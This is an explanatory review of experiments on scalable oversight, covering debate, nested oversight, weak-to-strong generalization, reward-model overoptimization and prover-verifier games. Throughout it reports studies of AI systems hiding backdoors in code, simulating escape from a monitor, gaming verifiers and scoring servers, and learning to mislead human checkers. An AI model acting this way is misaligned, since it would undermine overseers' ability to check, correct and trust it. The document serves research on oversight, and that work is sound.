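The theorems about debate describe players who argue as well as possible, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how real overseers cope with AI systems stronger than themselves. They can't test people against an AI system that surpasses everyone, because nobody could mark the results. Instead, they create a smaller gap by having a weaker AI system, or a person without expert knowledge, judge a stronger AI system on tasks where the researchers know the right answer.

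Most of these experiments compare only a few capability gaps, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested many in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had 14 language models of different strengths play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. Almost all of the models played both roles against one another.

### Separate ratings for overseer and opponent

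Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to turn wins and losses into a measure of skill. An AI system that is good at hiding a fault in a program may be poor at finding one, so each language model has two ratings in every game: $E_G$ for its play as overseer and $E_H$ for its play as opponent. The probability that the overseer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

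An overseer with the same rating as the AI system wins half the games. One rated 100 points lower wins 36%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

The experiment measured each language model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a rating of 1103, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had 1377.

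Engels and colleagues expected skill in a game to depend on general ability $g$ in three stages. Below some minimum $g_1$ a player is hopeless, as a toddler is at chess, and a little more ability changes nothing. Above $g_1$ the rating rises in a straight line,

$$E(g) = E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1),$$

where $E_1$ is the rating on the lower plateau and $\alpha$ is the slope. At some higher level $g_2$ the player has mastered the game and the rating levels off again. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

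One experiment used a game with a known solution. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. A player who can always leave a multiple of five wins. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the expected pattern of a low plateau, a rise, and a high plateau where the programs had found the winning strategy.

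Whether oversight gets easier or harder as both sides improve depends on how their slopes compare. If the overseer's slope is 2 and the opponent's is 1, giving both sides another 100 points of general ability moves the game 100 points in the overseer's favour. If the slopes are reversed, the game moves 100 points in the opponent's favour, even though the gap in general ability hasn't changed. A sound proof checker is an ideal case. The opponent's slope is zero because no amount of ability will get an invalid proof accepted.

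### Four games and their slopes

Engels and colleagues then measured both slopes in four games that resemble oversight:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the overseers. Ratings rose with general ability in both roles, but faster for the villagers.
- In Debate, which lasts three rounds, the debaters are the opponents and the judge is the overseer. More capable judges won more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.
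- In Backdoor Code, the opponent adds a hidden fault to a working program and the overseer inspects the result. The opponent's rating rose steeply and the overseer's hardly at all.
- In Wargames, the opponent plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the company's monitor. Another language model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeds. More capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did not.

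Backdoor Code looks the most worrying, because the opponent gains more from extra ability than the overseer does. But even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Among the faults that worked, those written by more capable systems were no harder to detect. The opponent's gain from extra ability therefore mostly reflects programming skill. That gain could shrink once every AI system can produce working code, or grow if later systems become better at concealment, which this experiment barely tested.

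The Debate result is the most encouraging, but it has another possible explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout. A more capable judge might have known more of the answers without being any better at evaluating arguments. In that case, the judge's advantage would disappear on questions that are too hard for it, which are the questions for which an overseer needs debate. The sample was also small, with 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

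The narrator in Wargames is another language model, so an opponent wins by describing actions that convince it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one. In all the games, the opponents were hostile only because they were instructed to be, and an AI system trained to deceive might be much better at deception.

### Nested oversight

An overseer that can't directly oversee a much stronger AI system might be able to do so in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted AI system checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer and checks a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the target system. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the success probabilities of the steps to get the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

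Suppose both slopes equal 1. Let $g$ be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the target, and let $d$ be the target's lead over the first overseer in the game itself. With $n$ equal steps, the chain succeeds with probability

$$\left(1 + 10^{(d - g + g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

The term $d - g$ is the opponent's advantage over an overseer of the same general ability, and $g/n$ is the extra advantage it gets from being one step ahead. Adding steps makes each one easier, but gives the chain more chances to fail. For a general gap of 400 points, the results are:

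| Number of steps | Target starts 400 points ahead in the game | They start level | Target starts 800 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 99.3% |

If an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and the target starts 400 points ahead, then the overseer in each step of a two-step chain is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. Both steps succeed only 6% of the time. Splitting the gap into more, shorter steps can't help, because even a step of almost zero length would succeed only about half the time.

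If the overseer and the system are evenly matched at the start despite the system's greater general ability, the game favours overseers. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the games, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. But an overseer would still lose 9% of the time to an opponent of equal general ability. Each extra step therefore adds another chance of failure, and a chain with enough steps is almost certain to fail.

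So nested oversight can improve results in a game where oversight already works well, but it can't make up for a game where oversight works poorly. Even in the best column of the table, it reduces the chance of failure only from 1.0% to 0.6%. To reduce that chance to one in 10,000, the target would have to start about 1,520 points behind the overseer in the game. Engels and colleagues also consider a case where developers repeat the process for each new AI system and a single failure means permanent loss of control. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after about 110 repetitions.

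Estimated success rates are much lower in the four real games. Using the slopes they measured and the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a general gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further for larger gaps. Debate has the highest rate largely because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

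These percentages are extrapolations. The language models in the experiment spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the straight lines continue beyond the measured range without reaching a plateau. All the models tested are also much less capable than those now in use.

Chatbot Arena ratings are a rough measure of general ability. People may vote for an answer because they like its tone, and Engels and colleagues suspect that such preferences explain why some weaker language models didn't fit the pattern in the token game. A gap of 400 points means that voters prefer the stronger system's answer 91% of the time, but this needn't correspond to any particular difference in the ability to hide or find faults. A measure of ability that spaced the systems differently would change the slopes and the best number of steps.

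Multiplying the probabilities also assumes the steps are independent. In the two-step chain with a 76% chance of success at each step, independence gives an overall chance of 58%. The overall chance would be 76% if the two failures always happened together and 52% if they never did. Engels and colleagues accept that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors worse or better.

A more serious assumption is that each system can be trusted by the time it oversees the next one. An overseer that wins a round of Backdoor Code has caught one hidden fault. Before the stronger system can become the next overseer, somebody has to establish that it is trustworthy in general, or make it so, and none of the games tests that. If an untrustworthy system is promoted by mistake, it may approve its successor whatever the successor does. The calculation counts this chain as a failure, but the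 people in charge would see a series of passed checks.

### Debates with a weaker judge

Engels and colleagues based their debates on an experiment in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Until then, researchers had mostly tested debate between language models on reading comprehension, with a text that the debaters could see and the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks, with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones.

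They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answered alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single AI system argued for an answer while the judge questioned it. Whether debate helped depended on the task:

- In three reading tasks, only the debaters could see the article. Debate made judges more accurate than answering alone without it, but not more accurate than judges who could read the article themselves.
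- In the other six tasks, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate gave weaker judges a small advantage over answering alone, or none.
- Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would have been right only half the time. Kenton and colleagues say themselves that this is probably a weak standard of comparison.

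Debate therefore helped most when the judge lacked a piece of evidence that a debater could quote. Debate would be useful to an overseer who hadn't seen the grid's inertia records, but the result is less reassuring if the overseer has all the records and can't work out what they imply.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were just as likely to believe it when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In debate, where an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more capable, though this effect was smaller than in previous work.

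More recent experiments help explain why the results vary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger AI system solve programming and logic problems. A second copy of the stronger system acted as critic and could agree with the solution or object to it. A weaker AI system then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers weighted the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions equally, so that a judge who approved everything would score badly. They compared this score with the one from consultancy, where the judge heard only from the system defending its solution.

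| Stronger system and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points |
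| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't predict whether the critic helps. Qwen3.5-122B and its judge had the smallest gap, yet the critic helped a good deal (by 7.3 points even with simpler instructions to the judge). The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a benefit, the two were about equally good at this. The gap that matters here is the one in checking ability, which can be small even when the gap in solving is large.

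The judge also has to do some checking itself. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, having started to summarise what the critic said instead. The judges that benefited kept checking for themselves and mostly used the critic's objections to reject wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

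In these experiments, nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference, although in theory each further round lets a judge decide harder questions. The judges could already see the whole solution, so one good objection was probably enough. The result is weak evidence about arguments too long for a judge to read.

Debate may also work differently for human judges than for AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and eight AI systems as judges of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the subject.

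People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. So debate corrected some false beliefs, but people were still wrong over 40% of the time. They could tell to some extent when they were right. Of the judgments they held with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. An overseer could act on confident judgments and withhold approval from everything else, if leaving most questions undecided were acceptable.

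Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than random guessing. The human judges had more room to improve because they started below 50%, but this can't fully explain the difference between human and AI judges. Carro and colleagues also instructed the AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Some then improved by seven to ten points, while others hardly changed.

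These results are a problem for nested oversight, because people can judge only the first step and AI systems have to judge the rest. Adding more AI judges didn't solve the problem, as panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels of copies of one language model, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different language models showed the reverse, and discussion improved the accuracy of the larger ones from 58% to 64%. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence was 65.3% accurate, which was better than a single judge.

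### Overseers who already know the AI system's answer

In many debate experiments the judge has no reason to favour either side, but in practice an overseer often sees the AI system's answer and knows that the system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested how well people judge in that situation.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered alone, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked, then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's original answer was right on three of the four.

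People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI system's original answer. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading these arguments didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others), but it did help them on the questions that the AI system had got wrong.

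Each person faced one question that the AI system had originally answered wrongly. They answered correctly in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the AI system had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, people were right for some unrelated reason, such as entering the opposite of what they meant. In the other 40, about one in five of the 192, they caught the error by finding contradictions or by piecing together what they had learned from their questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI system that is wrong but consistent, or that deceives competently.

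The second study gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. About half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list made no significant difference. People with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Ten people who did the research without AI help also scored 73%.

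The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one. An overseer auditing a world model could make the same mistake, since most of the model's equations can be correct even when an important variable is missing.

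An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone, and suggested that careful questioning had helped. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded partly through a simpler strategy of answering for themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't.

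This strategy helps only as long as people know things that the AI system doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the AI system is right on a share $a$ of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score

$$0.2 + 0.8a.$$

If the AI system is right 60% of the time, the pair scores 68%. If it is right 95% of the time, they score 96%, so the gain falls from eight points to one. The gain disappears once the AI system knows everything the person knows. Recchia and colleagues conclude that people's advantage shrinks as AI systems improve. They didn't measure the decline across successive AI systems, but it follows if this strategy produced the earlier success. They also tested only simple forms of assistance, so better ones might still do better than simply trusting the AI system.

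### Learning from a weaker teacher

An overseer can also supply the labels that an AI system learns from. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker AI system labels a set of examples, such as which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, and developers train a stronger system on those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and a stronger system that copied the weaker one exactly would be no better than it. But the stronger system may already be able to tell good answers from bad ones, and need the labels only to learn what the task is. It can then ignore some of the weaker system's mistakes.

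Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

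Burns and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that students could be more accurate than the labels they had learned from, an ability that Engels and colleagues call surprising. But in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that most early methods of this kind recovered only about 20% of the gap on new chat, mathematics and code tasks.

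Wen and colleagues then had AI agents work on the problem. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for five days, running their own experiments and sharing the results. They reached 0.97 and cost about $18,000.

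One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, shows how a student can do so much better than its teacher. It searches the student's internal calculations for a pattern that consistently separates the two chatbot answers, whichever comes first. The pattern doesn't reveal which side means "better", so the method picks the interpretation that matches most of the teacher's labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the pattern and the teacher agree. Most of the knowledge comes from the student because the teacher does little more than indicate which side of the pattern means "better".

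This works if the clearest pattern in the student corresponds to what the overseer wants to know. The human simulator described earlier, which reports what a person would believe, could also give consistent answers and agree with most of a teacher's labels. A student that recovers almost all of the gap in judging chatbot answers could still report what a person would believe, instead of what is true, on questions where every available teacher is wrong in the same way.

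The agents' methods also transferred better to mathematics than to coding. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the best result from the researchers' own methods. Another of the agents' leading methods recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

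Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger language model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is, combines this estimate with the student's initial preference, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small student, but it improved Sonnet 4's result by only half a point, which is within the range of chance. Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude, but they haven't shown that a better way would work.

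The transfer results are better evidence than the score of 0.97, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring and so adapt their methods to the test. Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

A follow-up in August 2026 studied a different problem, so it isn't a replication. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, as measured by public tests. The best methods reduced all ten significantly. Anthropic cautions that such tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

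The agents could make progress on weak-to-strong generalization because a server with the correct labels scored every attempt. An overseer checking an AI system that is better than any person has no such server, so it can't calculate what share of the gap a method has recovered. Wen and colleagues hope that a method that works across many tasks with known answers could be trusted on tasks without them. The drop from 0.94 in mathematics to 0.47 in coding shows how much a method's success can change between tasks, and researchers could see that drop only because they had the answers to both.

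## Experiments in which an AI system is optimised against a weaker checker

In most of the experiments so far, the AI system stayed the same while an overseer judged it. But developers also use checks to choose among a system's answers and to train it. Both uses favour answers that pass the check, including those that pass only because the check is mistaken, much as a planner favours plans that look good only because its world model is wrong.

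### Repeating attempts until one passes

The simplest way to optimise against a checker is to let an AI system try a problem again and again and keep the first answer that passes. Suppose 10% of attempts are right and always pass, and 5% of the wrong ones also pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones get through, so about 31% of accepted answers are wrong. Further attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change this percentage. If a share $a$ of attempts is right and a share $f$ of the wrong ones passes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

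$$\frac{(1-a)f}{a+(1-a)f}.$$

On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are right, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to about 83% with the same checker. If $f$ is zero, as with a sound proof checker, no accepted answer is wrong, however rare right answers are. A second check that also passes 5% of wrong answers would reduce the 83% to about 20%, provided its mistakes are independent of the first's.

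Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect on short programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used each problem's standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests as a proxy for correctness. Weaker language models more often wrote programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of them couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

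They also found that answers accepted after many attempts were less reliable than those accepted early. The system solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so the answers accepted later come mostly from hard problems. For example, suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half, and the checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. About 13% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong. If the system keeps trying until every problem has an accepted answer, about 44% of the accepted answers are wrong.

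The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four language models in that comparison, even if computing was free. In the 31% example, it would be best not to use the system at all if the harm from a wrong answer was more than about 2.2 times the benefit of a right one.

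### How the true score rises and then falls

Repeated sampling leaves $f$ unchanged, but training can increase it because the system learns to produce the kinds of answer that pass. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. Developers then train the AI system to earn high scores from the reward model.

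In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

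They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original behaviour, they used $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original probabilities of answers. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is

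$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Its change from the starting level followed one of two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The formula for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Beyond the return to zero, the system is worse than before training, although the proxy rates it much better.

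Best-of-$n$ is a mild form of optimisation because the distance grows slowly with $n$. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion. An experiment that stops early may therefore show no harm. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports no fall in the gold score with up to 256 answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to look for one.

Larger proxies gave better results. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy size, but $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the optimisation early.

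Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the true score then rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score, so it doesn't fall as the proxy score rises. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as very high proxy scores for some bad answers.

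A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

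$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More data raises it only slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every question, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise it by about 8%.

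In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the theorem assumes that the AI system starts with no knowledge of which answers are better. In weak-to-strong generalization the student has such knowledge, so it can improve more than the labels alone would allow. The theorem also assumes that errors in the comparisons are random, so it doesn't cover an overseer who consistently prefers the wrong answer on some kinds of question.

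### Which mistakes a system learns to exploit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a verifier gave credit for each criterion it considered met. Some training runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three much more capable AI systems then marked the same answers as a check on the verifier's scores.

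Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the verifier had just started giving credit. With the weak verifier, the share of these new credits that the panel unanimously rejected rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical test, the system trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

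The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A stronger checker of the same type may therefore give the AI system fewer mistakes to exploit, but still of every kind.

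Some checking errors are harmless. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares seven flawed verifiers with an exact one during training. Verifiers that were too lenient caused harm, but errors that left the ranking of answers unchanged did not. A flaw also matters only if the system sometimes produces an answer that exploits it, because training can't reward an answer that never appears. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained system matched any of 14 known ways to fool a judge. Auditing the judge alone is therefore not enough to predict which flaws training will reinforce. A judge that was adequate for one AI system may also fail with the next if the new system produces answers that the old one never did.

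A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well it trains another system. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of several sizes to compare short stories, then used them to train story-writing systems. A judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold scorer. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold scorer more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight comparisons, the judges that answered at once trained the better writer, according to the gold scorer. In another test, a judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

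Results differ on whether a more capable system exploits its checker sooner. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for systems with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with 14 and 32 billion parameters and found the same rise in wrong credits at each size. But larger writers peaked sooner when Raychev and colleagues used a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. The largest writer, with 8 billion parameters, peaked after about 130 training steps, a 4-billion writer after about 320, and the two smaller ones after about 460, near the end of the run. The largest writer also reached the highest peak, so stopping its training at that point would have given the best result.

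Over-optimisation can also destroy abilities the system already had. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model was trained on legal questions, and its reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

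### When the checker is a person

In all these experiments, the checker was a program or another AI system, and people could have rejected many of the bad answers by reading them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could also make wrong answers more convincing to people.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its training reward came either from a model that imitated human judgments on this task or from one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second, a language model wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests, which stood in for the few simple tests people usually write.

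The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments, and none of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
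|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the system's answers after it was trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the system got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain them. People didn't make less effort either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained system's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the system misled people far less often. The researchers point out that developers who look through a few examples could be fooled in the same way.

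The cause of this result is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. According to comments on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen defends the set-up as realistic.

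If the critique is right, people may still have been fooled as often as the table shows, but by a system trained with a more flawed reward than developers normally use. The table would then not be evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. A convincing replication would need the corrected code for all three set-ups and new human judges.

### Training systems to give checkable answers

Developers can train the AI system to give answers that a weak checker can judge, instead of improving the checker. A prover-verifier game does this by training a strong prover and a weaker verifier against each other. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used this method for school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can easily tell whether it is correct.

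They first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a prover only to get the right answer, and its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. The game repeats the following steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
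2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. A new verifier learns from a mixture that includes both kinds of solution from earlier rounds.

A style of argument that makes wrong solutions as convincing as right ones stops convincing the verifier once it has seen enough examples. The helpful prover then has to write solutions in which any error would be visible.

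Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions more quickly and reliably. By the end, it solved many more problems than before training, and its solutions were just as legible. The training used a small AI verifier and no people, so the improvement carried over from the verifier to people. People also found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

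Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be right. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Training also depended on the verifier's size, and went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When it was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were again hard to read and the verifier stopped becoming more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some capability gaps are too wide for any verification, and that a prover similar to its verifier can easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They can't rule out poor training settings as the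 cause.

Larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers solely to attack the verifiers from each round. Attacks on a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power failed after the first round, at least within 8,000 training steps, while attacks on a verifier with a thousandth still succeeded in later rounds. These results measure how much effort an attack takes. They don't rule out success by a more capable attacker, since all the attackers came from the same family of language models as the prover.

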